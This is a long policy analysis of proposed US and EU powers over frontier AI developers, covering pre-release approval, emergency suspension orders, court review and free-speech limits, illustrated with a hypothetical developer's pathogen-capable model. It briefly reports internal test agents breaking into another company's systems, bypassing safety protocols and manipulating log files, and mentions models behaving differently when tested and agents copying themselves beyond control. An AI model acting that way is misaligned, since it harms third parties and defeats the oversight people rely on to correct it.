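Lawsuits over horse racing have tested how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of the sport's safety and drug rules, under the Federal Trade Commission. One federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the commission had too little say over the rules. Congress gave the commission more say, but in 2024 the same court objected that the private authority could still investigate and punish people largely on its own. Other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts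 to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

As the FRONTIER Act now stands, IVOs can only examine, recommend and refer, which keeps them well within the limits on giving government power to private firms. A sponsor could try to close the gap over Quillon's poor security by making an IVO's recommendations binding, but that would let a private firm, chosen and paid by one developer, impose costs that a court might see as government coercion. It would be safer to require the IVO to send its recommendation to the Under Secretary, who would adopt, change or reject it after hearing from Quillon, and would sign any order.

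## The power to require approval before training or release

Rules, inspections and assessors' reports all let the developer decide when to release a model. An approval requirement makes it illegal to train or release the model until the government, or a body it recognizes, permits it. The requirement's practical effect depends on who bears the burden of proof and on what happens if no decision is made.

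Suppose officials test Quillon's pathogen model for a month and the results are inconclusive. Quillon can't release the model if the law requires it to show that its safeguards work, but it can if officials have to show that the model is dangerous. If officials are too short of staff to start testing, Quillon would have to wait indefinitely under some statutes, while under others it could release the model the day after the deadline.

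Merger review gives the government much less power than licensing does. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but they can then complete the merger unless antitrust officials persuade a court to stop it.

### A test that nobody can fail

A mandatory test is even weaker if no official can act on the result, as under the Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Senate. The bill lets a developer deploy its model once it cooperates with the Energy Department's testing program, which gives the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill does not let the Energy Secretary refuse a release because the report is alarming, and it does not require the developer to fix anything. Quillon could read that its model helps laypeople grow a pathogen and still release the model that afternoon.

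An official might argue that a developer hasn't "participated" until the testing is finished. That reading would turn the bill into a licensing scheme with no standard and no deadline, and a court would probably reject it, since the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data. The Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan that recommends licensing requirements, among other things, so the sponsors seem to have expected the real approval power to come later.

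MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from a research institute concerned about human extinction, found only "a handful of small issues" with the bill. The bill's lack of a power to refuse approval seems like a larger problem. A stronger Senate bill from December 2024, which has since expired, would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

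### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What the developer must wait for | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Nothing, once it has cooperated with testing | Nobody | None | Developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | Review before first release, and again after a substantial modification | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Developer may release |
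| Jayapal's charters | A charter to operate, and approval of each high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for smaller ones; federal officials for systems | Charter needs reapproval every 10 years; none stated for systems | Company may not operate, or may not release the system |
| Amodei's outline | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next | A qualified agency | About 60 to 90 days, which the agency can extend | Developer may proceed |

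The American AI Security Act comes closest to a working review. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would receive the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. The sponsors allow only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, so Quillon would wait at most 60 days, whether or not the agency answered.

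That default gives the government a strong reason to staff the office properly. But developers may be tempted to submit a confusing mass of files late in the review period, and officials may be tempted to send a long list of vague recommendations just before the deadline. The statute could address both problems by starting the review period only when the submission is complete and requiring officials to give reasons for each recommendation.

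Rep. Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well as the model. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, compares the proposed company charter to a national bank charter combined with the federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. The Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, charters national banks, but under Jayapal's framework, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, Congress itself would approve every company worth $1 billion or more, which covers all the leading developers.

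Congress has used renewable charters before, with bad results. In 1791 it chartered the first Bank of the United States for 20 years. The bank closed in 1811 after renewal failed by one vote in the House and by the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The country then fought the War of 1812 without a national bank, and Congress chartered a new one in 1816. If renewing an AI charter required an ordinary act of Congress, 41 senators could shut down a company by blocking a vote, for reasons that might have nothing to do with safety. A ten-year term is also far too long to catch a problem like Quillon's, so nearly all the protection would come from the separate approval of high-risk systems.

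The newest proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published on November 30. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to slow development enough for safety work to keep up. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. The government, or third parties it authorizes, would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable or if a model's safeguards fell short of the standard for its abilities. Evaluators inside the company would have nearly the same access as an employee. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full summary in Japanese.

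Amodei's outline would bar a model that is much more capable than its predecessors from helping to build the next generation for 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study it. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exception for safety work, and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

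The November outline is a big change from the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. The News International reports that under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request and on proof of an imminent catastrophic risk. The outline would let officials intervene earlier, but it is an essay rather than a bill and doesn't specify who has to prove what. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the outline and asks who decides whether a risk assessment is good enough. Unless the law settles this, a developer could comply with a document written only to meet the requirement. Others would ban the most powerful systems instead of creating an approval process for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas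 Democrat, told followers that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control."

### What drug law learned about silence

American drug law once had almost the same default as the American AI Security Act. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected or postponed the date. The company had to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was too overworked to act in time.

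In September 1960 Frances Kelsey at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety data were thin. Each time the deadline for automatic approval approached, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. This went on for more than a year, until doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug works.

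Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to sell a new drug without an approved application. The FDA must refuse an application that lacks the required evidence. The law gives the agency 180 days to act, but the drug stays off the market if the agency is late. The FDA works to targets it negotiates with the industry, which are about a year from submission for an ordinary new drug and eight months for a priority one. It meets them roughly nine times in ten. Reviews often took more than two years before 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge fees and hire reviewers with the money. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The FDA's drug center had more than 5,000 employees in early 2025 and approves around 50 novel drugs a year, though it also does much other work.

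A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but it may begin testing the drug on people 30 days after sending the agency its plan unless the agency orders a hold. Congress could take the same approach to AI by requiring a short notice period before a developer uses a new model internally and approval before the developer releases it.

Chemicals law contains a compromise for missed deadlines. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not finish its review within 90 days. Congress now requires the agency to decide first, and the agency must refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline. The refund is small, but it penalizes the agency for delay without exposing the public to an unreviewed product.

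### What reactor law learned about momentum

The Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to build or run a commercial reactor without a license, so nobody can build one until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acts. The NRC may grant a license only if it finds "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public," and the applicant has to supply whatever information the NRC needs to make that finding.

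Reviews by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had about 2,800 employees in 2025, have been slow. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 and got their license in February 2012. NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million on the application. The NRC can go faster. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming about a year and a half after accepting the application. A presidential order from May 2025 requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

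Reactor builders traditionally needed a permit to build and a license to operate, which resembles separate approvals for training and release. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), labor unions challenged a construction permit for the Fermi reactor near Detroit because the government had put off its final safety finding until the operating license. The unions argued that officials would find it very hard to refuse the license once the company had spent so much. The Supreme Court upheld the permit, seven to two, reasoning that the company was building at its own risk. The reactor got its operating license, and some of its fuel melted in October 1966. A loose piece of metal caused the accident, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped the plant, so the case doesn't prove the unions right. But an agency that let Quillon spend a billion dollars on training would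 feel the same pressure to approve release. A statute should at least provide that permission to train creates no expectation of permission to release.

### Six models a year and a 60-day review

Suppose Quillon finishes a new model every two months, starting on January 1, and each review takes 60 days. The first model goes on sale on March 2, just after the second enters review. Quillon still releases six models a year, but its customers use a model about two months older than its best one. The delay doesn't grow as long as reviewers are free when each model arrives.

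The agency may not have enough review teams. If five developers each release at this pace, it will receive 30 models a year and need to review about five at a time. Four teams, each reviewing one model at a time, can complete only 24. After a year the backlog is about six models, and a model at the back of the line waits nearly three months for its two-month review to start. If developers must wait for the agency's answer, Quillon's customers get the model almost five months late. If models are approved by default when the agency misses its deadline, roughly one in five is released unreviewed, and nothing ensures that those models are harmless. A fifth team would let the agency review all 30, and would cost little compared with either outcome.

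The pace could easily be higher. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the law counted each variant as a new model, one company could keep four teams busy. The law could also discourage repairs during a review. Suppose Quillon finds on day 45 that a better filter would block the pathogen answers. If adding it restarts the clock, the safer version comes out on day 105, so the company has a reason to leave the filter out until after approval. The rule should let a developer strengthen safeguards during a review without restarting the clock.

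Amodei's waiting period has a different effect because the delay can accumulate. If each generation takes two months to build and depends on help from the one before, a 60-day wait doubles the cycle to four months, and Quillon gets three generations a year instead of six. With a 90-day wait, it gets between two and three. These are the largest slowdowns to expect, since Quillon could keep working with its older models during the wait, and the wait would apply only after a large jump in ability.

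David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, expects the queue to be the main result. In August, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called pre-release testing a "DMV for AI" and said that the FAA and FDA take years to approve products. That is accurate for many aircraft and drugs, but most of those years go into development and trials that the company runs. The fairer warning from drug law is that reviews were slow until somebody paid for reviewers. (Sacks also expects regulatory capture, which is partly an argument about who should hold the power.)

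### When harm cannot be undone

The argument for requiring approval starts from the claim that some harm is irreversible. This is plainly true of published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The government could order Quillon to switch off a model on its own servers, as it did with Claude Fable 5, so the claim is only partly true there. Critics of licensing say that a fast order is enough, and for most faults it probably is. It isn't enough if an attacker needs only a few days of access, since instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, stay useful after the model has gone.

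AI systems can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to an independent review described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, hundreds of agents had bypassed safety protocols and manipulated log files, and OpenAI didn't know for a week. The Risk Evaluation Act would have required OpenAI to take part in federal testing, but its ban on deployment would not have covered these agents, because the ban applies only when a developer gives access outside its own custody. *Free to Build* (AI Central, 2026) found the same distinction in Washington's June proposals, which regulated the use of AI and left its development to the developers.

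Anyone who takes irreversible harm seriously therefore has a reason to require approval for internal use as well. But frontier developers run experiments constantly and have to run a model to test it, so an agency that had to approve every run would stop safety research along with everything else. Approval could instead be required only at a few points where the danger rises sharply, such as giving a new model access to the internet or letting it write the company's own code unsupervised. Testing in a sealed environment could remain exempt.

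### Whether officials can tell in advance

An approval requirement also assumes that someone can judge a model's safety before people use it, which is the weakest part of the argument. Drug reviewers compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and reactor engineers can calculate how steel behaves under heat. AI testers have no comparable method for showing that a model is safe. They can try thousands of attacks on its safeguards and still miss one that an amateur soon finds. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

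A regulator can approve a dangerous product even when its testing methods are good. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Approval may even make things worse if customers stop checking for themselves. In September 2026, Amodei thought that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, and there is no standard test for that ability.

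But a sensible law would have officials ask narrow questions rather than certify that a model is safe in every respect, because testers are much better at finding a specific dangerous ability than at proving that none exists. Quillon's own staff found that the model could help a layperson grow a pathogen, and government scientists with access to classified information might find such an ability sooner. Officials would ask whether the model can give that help, and Quillon would have to show that its filters stop a skilled team that spends two weeks trying to get it. For dangers that nobody can yet measure, approval adds little beyond time for people to look, though that may still be worth having. Noah Smith, whose blog published the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, writes in the introduction that slower development could conceivably allow time for other precautions,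 including better security around biology labs.

### What two months cost

Finally, delay has to cost less than the errors it prevents. The earlier example of Quillon's model assumed $40 billion in benefits and an attack that would kill 10,000 people, a loss valued at $130 billion. If the benefits arrive evenly over two years, a two-month delay loses about $3.3 billion. If the review would catch the danger half the time, it prevents more harm than the delay costs when the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent. At 10 percent, the review prevents $6.5 billion in expected harm, but at 1 percent it prevents only $650 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

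The numbers are invented, and reasonable people would change all of them, but they show why a uniform review is hard to defend. Most models carry far less than a 5 percent chance of a massacre, so holding each of them for 60 days would do more harm than good. It would be better to screen every model briefly, perhaps for a week, and fully review only those that show a dangerous ability.

Opponents point to harms that the calculation leaves out. People who would have benefited from an earlier release are hard to identify, whereas victims of a bad approval appear on the news, so a cautious official tends to wait. AIDS patients made this complaint about the FDA in 1988, when more than a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters, and the agency later created faster routes for serious diseases. A model that finds software flaws also helps defenders, who would have to wait two months for it.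 Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day review would use up a noticeable part of that lead in products on sale, but less of the lead in research, because a release-only rule lets Quillon keep working with the model while it waits.

### The free-speech objection

Quillon could also argue that a law requiring permission to release a model is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. But in 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, on national security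 grounds. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

Courts have not settled whether a model is speech, though they have mostly agreed that computer code can be. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a mathematician to get an export license before posting encryption code was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights fit that reasoning less naturally, since they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument.

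*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps the government most. A website had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did when run. Courts apply a more lenient test to such laws, which must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. By that reasoning, Congress could restrict model weights that anyone can run to get usable help with a pathogen.

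Quillon would reply that the NSA's reviewers are judging content, because they look at what the model tells people. Only one well-known ruling has directly addressed chatbot output. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide, and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point. The August 2026 ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon is of limited help, because the judge found retaliation for the company's own public criticism. Even if a model has no rights, its users may have a right to receive its output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail, although the senders abroad had no obvious First Amendment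 claim.

A carefully written approval statute could survive even if courts decide that models are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a system that required a state board to approve every film before a theater could show it, but explained what safeguards would make such a system constitutional. The censor must grant the license or go to court within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of proof there, and the court must rule quickly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court dropped most of these demands for permits that don't depend on content, such as those for large events in a park, but still required clear standards and a route to court.

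The *Freedman* safeguards conflict with drug-style licensing, in which the applicant carries the burden of proof and cannot proceed until the agency approves. On deadlines, the American AI Security Act is closer to what *Freedman* requires. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting different rules for selling access to a model and for publishing its weights. Selling access through Quillon's servers looks like an ordinary service, so the law could require Quillon to prove that its safeguards work. Publishing weights looks more like publishing a book, so the law could give the agency 60 days to clear them or go to court, where it would have to prove the danger. The law could also keep the weights unpublished for a few more weeks while a judge decides.

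## The power to order a named developer to correct or stop

Reviewers can judge a model only on what testers have found before approval. Some faults appear later, once millions of people are using the model, and a developer can also fail to maintain its safeguards after the review. To deal with a problem at one company, an agency needs the power to order that company to correct it or stop.

A corrective order requires a company to fix a deficiency by a set date, and the agency can issue one without finding an emergency. An emergency order requires a company to suspend or restrict an activity immediately because of an imminent danger. Suppose Quillon's security is so poor that a competent spy could steal the weights of its pathogen model. A corrective order might give Quillon 60 days to rebuild its systems while it kept selling the model. If a spy were already inside the network, an emergency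 order could require Quillon to disconnect the servers that afternoon.

The law can require a hearing before a corrective order takes effect, because the company has time to contest it. In an emergency, the hearing has to come afterward, and the company loses money while it waits. Most disputes about emergency orders therefore concern how soon the company gets a hearing, who decides, and when the order expires.

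### Orders in aviation, nuclear power, banking and medicine

| Order | Trigger | Evidence needed | Prior notice | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation emergency order, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | An air-safety emergency that requires immediate action | The FAA administrator's opinion, with facts that can survive an appeal | None | No fixed limit, but the FAA must start a proceeding at once | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
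| Nuclear order, 10 CFR 2.202 | A violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other sufficient facts | Stated allegations; "adequate evidence" if the order takes effect at once | Normally 20 days to answer; none if safety requires it or the violation was willful | Until the NRC changes or lifts it | Agency hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Bank cease-and-desist order, 12 U.S.C. 1818(b) | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a violation of law or a written agreement | The record of a hearing, unless the bank consents | Notice of charges, usually 30 to 60 days before the hearing | Until the regulator or a court ends it | Federal appeals court, within 30 days |
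| Temporary bank order, 12 U.S.C. 1818(c) | A practice likely to weaken the bank or hurt depositors before the hearing process ends | The regulator's own determination | None, since the notice of charges can arrive with the order | Until the case ends | Federal district court, within 10 days |
| Medical-device order, 21 U.S.C. 360h(e) | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A finding by the FDA | None before sales stop; a hearing before any recall | Until the FDA lifts it | FDA hearing within 10 days, then federal court |

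Banking law distinguishes most clearly between the power to stop and the power to correct. Under section 1818(b), a regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and to take "affirmative action," such as hiring better managers or selling risky assets. Section 1818(c) covers cases that can't wait for a hearing, and it lets the bank challenge the order in court almost immediately.

A corrective order can be severe without closing a business. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management and risk controls. The bank consented to the order and kept serving customers during the seven years it took to satisfy the Fed, which lifted the limit in June 2025. A similar order could let Quillon keep selling its current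 model but bar it from training a larger one until it had fixed its security.

The aviation statute gives officials the most freedom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used section 46105(c) to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the order lasted 20 months. An open-ended order was reasonable for a plane that plainly needed repairs, but one would be harder to trust when experts disagree about the danger. Pilots and airlines can get a quick review if the FAA suspends their certificates in an emergency. They have two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there really is an emergency, and the Board must decide within five days.

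The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same procedure for orders to correct and orders to stop, under a regulation based on the Atomic Energy Act. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered American plants to add backup equipment and better instruments for their spent-fuel pools by the end of 2016 at the latest. Nobody thought an American reactor was about to melt down, and the NRC could issue the orders without claiming that one was.

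### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92, either through the developer's programming interface or by examining the source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern." The article does not require the danger to be imminent, so the Commission can use it to correct problems as well as to respond to emergencies.

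The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Otherwise the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although it can shorten this in urgent cases. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

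Four months is too short to judge these powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the act. Because the dialogue is private, its first results may look to outsiders like voluntary changes by a developer. European measures apply only to the European market, though a company that builds a better filter for Europe will probably use it in the United States too.

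### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

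Suppose on March 1 the Secretary learns of a widely shared trick that gets usable pathogen instructions out of Quillon's model, which is already on sale. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the Secretary must first give Quillon notice, a chance to cure the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps, so a few hours might be enough. If the danger is too imminent even for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and then promptly offer Quillon the chance to cure.

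The order must describe the danger and the restrictions, set a timeline for compliance, and state what would end it. It must also describe any repair that could remove the danger, but the Secretary can act even when nobody knows of one. The Secretary could limit the restrictions to certain users, purposes or channels, or apply them only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, Quillon might have to block biology questions until it had a working filter, while customers kept using the model to write code. The June letter to Anthropic did not offer the option of limited restrictions like these.

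#### The hearing

Quillon has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and may appoint a hearing officer. The Secretary must also share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

That phrase also appears in the NRC's rule on orders that take effect at once. The NRC explained in 1992 that it required something close to probable cause, meaning reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to believe the charges. If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, the Secretary won't have to prove that Quillon's model would probably kill anyone. This standard seems right for a short suspension, but it is low for a long one.

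The duty to share information has no exception for classified material. If the best evidence came from an intercepted message between foreign agents, the Secretary would have to show it to Quillon or rely on something else. Courts and agencies often handle this problem with lawyers who hold security clearances, and one sentence in the bill could provide for them.

#### The final order

The Secretary may replace the provisional order with a final one only while the provisional order is in force. Quillon must first have had a hearing and received a decision, or have let the ten days pass without requesting a hearing. A final order also requires a full written finding, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who wants to avoid that work therefore has a reason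 not to publish any methods. Congress could address this by requiring the department to publish some within a year.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 10 | March 11 | Last day for Quillon to request a hearing |
| 40 | April 10 | Last day for a decision, if Quillon asked on day 10 |
| 45 | April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has already replaced it |
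| 134 | July 13 | A final order signed on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order can also end earlier, because it lapses seven days after the hearing decision. Quillon should therefore apply quickly. If it applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order can't last beyond day 38. If it applies on day 10 and the Secretary uses the full 30 days, the 45-day limit leaves five days to issue the final order.

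A late decision would be much more serious. If the hearing request were still undecided on day 45, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary could not issue a final one. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts had materially changed. A dangerous model could go back on sale simply because a hearing officer fell ill. Letting a judge extend the provisional order by a week for good cause would prevent this.

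#### Six weeks without a judge

No court may review or block a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. Quillon's first ordinary chance to challenge the order in court could come in mid-April, after its model had been off the market for more than six weeks. The federal district court in Washington would have sole jurisdiction. It would have to set a schedule within ten days but would have no deadline for a ruling. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it, which the judge could do only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

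If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, Quillon may never get ordinary review of it, because there is no final order to challenge. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could do so for 45 days on weak evidence and then drop the matter. The ban on repeat orders would usually prevent the Secretary from doing this more than once.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Quillon might instead argue that the section is valid but that the Secretary used it to punish the company for criticizing the president, and the exception doesn't clearly cover that claim. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A court would probably hear Quillon's claim anyway, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress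 must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "or any order issued under it" to the exception.

The public would also know little at first. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, though congressional committees get copies of provisional orders within three days. Customers could lose a model for six weeks without an official explanation, much as they did for less than three weeks in June.

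#### Renewal and rescission

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding for each renewal based on the current facts. The bill doesn't require another hearing. Quillon could challenge each renewal in court, or it could ask the Secretary to rescind the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

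The Secretary must rescind an order, or part of it, once Quillon has met its conditions or the imminent risk has gone. This is much better than the arrangement in June, when nobody outside the government knew what would satisfy the government. But the protection still depends heavily on how the conditions are written. Quillon can meet a condition such as "Block the known trick and pass a two-week test by the department's team", whereas "Show that the model is safe" would let the Secretary decide for as long as they liked whether it had been met.

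#### Copies and descendants

If an order named only one model, Quillon could evade it by adjusting the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. Section 8 therefore extends the order to any version made by modifying the model's weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. It also covers any model developed after the order that was trained in substantial part using the first model's outputs, weights or internal workings. The Secretary can make exceptions to both rules.

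The Secretary would need to use those exceptions. A repaired version of Quillon's model counts as a modified version, so it would stay off the market until the Secretary rescinded or changed the order. If Quillon had planned to train its next model partly on the first one's computer code, the order would block that model too, even if it could not provide any information about pathogens. A sensible order would exempt versions that pass a stated test.

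An order binds only Quillon, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would cover a cloud company that kept running the model for Quillon, but not a rival that had independently trained its own model on answers from Quillon's model. The Secretary would need a separate order for the rival, and could issue one only if the rival was itself a frontier developer.

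### Whether an official or a judge should act first

The AI Kill Switch Act would also let an official act first. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would also have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. That requirement would make the other bills more effective, since a shutdown order achieves little if the developer can't carry it out. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours because users reached it through the company's own service. Agents that had copied themselves onto other people's computers might be much harder to stop.

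The kill switch bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the company must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the department could cover it only by treating it as part of an older product. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might miss a case like the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began in an internal evaluation.

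Anthropic's October draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a court to suspend a model, and no agency could act alone, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. That list apparently leaves out chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's position may have changed since then, because its chief executive's November outline would let officials block a release.

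The argument for involving a judge is that a mistaken order is very expensive and the company usually can't recover the loss. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion if the government suspended all its models for 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who accused a company would also decide whether the accusation was right. A judge has no stake in the outcome, and having to persuade one would discourage officials from acting on a rumor or a grudge.

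Judges can also act quickly. Under the federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks, sometimes without hearing from the other side, and the order can last 14 days. The longer delay may come before the government files the case. Congress requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to go to court over imminently hazardous products. In December 1986 the commission voted to do so over all-terrain vehicles, which had been involved in hundreds of deaths. The Justice Department did not file the case until a year later, together with a settlement that presumably took some of that time to negotiate.

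A judge with one afternoon to assess evidence about pathogens might also defer to the government's scientists. The review would then do little for the company and make the public wait longer. If the judge asked for more proof, the model would stay on sale while the government looked for it. Letting the agency issue an order before a judge reviews it puts the burden of waiting on the company rather than on the people the model might harm, which is a good reason to do so when the possible harm is a massacre.

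The Constitution generally permits an agency to issue such an order before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, in part because mine owners could get a prompt review afterward. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension. But a grand jury had already found probable cause to indict the banker, and the evidence against Quillon would have had no such independent review.

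The main problem with section 8 is the six-week wait before a judge can review the order. Surveillance law has a better model, which lets the attorney general authorize national security wiretaps immediately in an emergency but requires an application to a court within seven days. An order on a frontier model could likewise take effect at once and lapse after seven days unless a judge found adequate evidence for it. Under that rule, the government could have acted just as fast in June, and Anthropic would have been before a judge by the 19th. Congress could also copy the banking rule and let the developer decide whether to go to court, which would spare judges the cases that companies don't contest.

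### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Taken literally, this means the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster can be years away. A weakness that might help someone build a weapon in 2030 could therefore qualify now, because the risk already exists.

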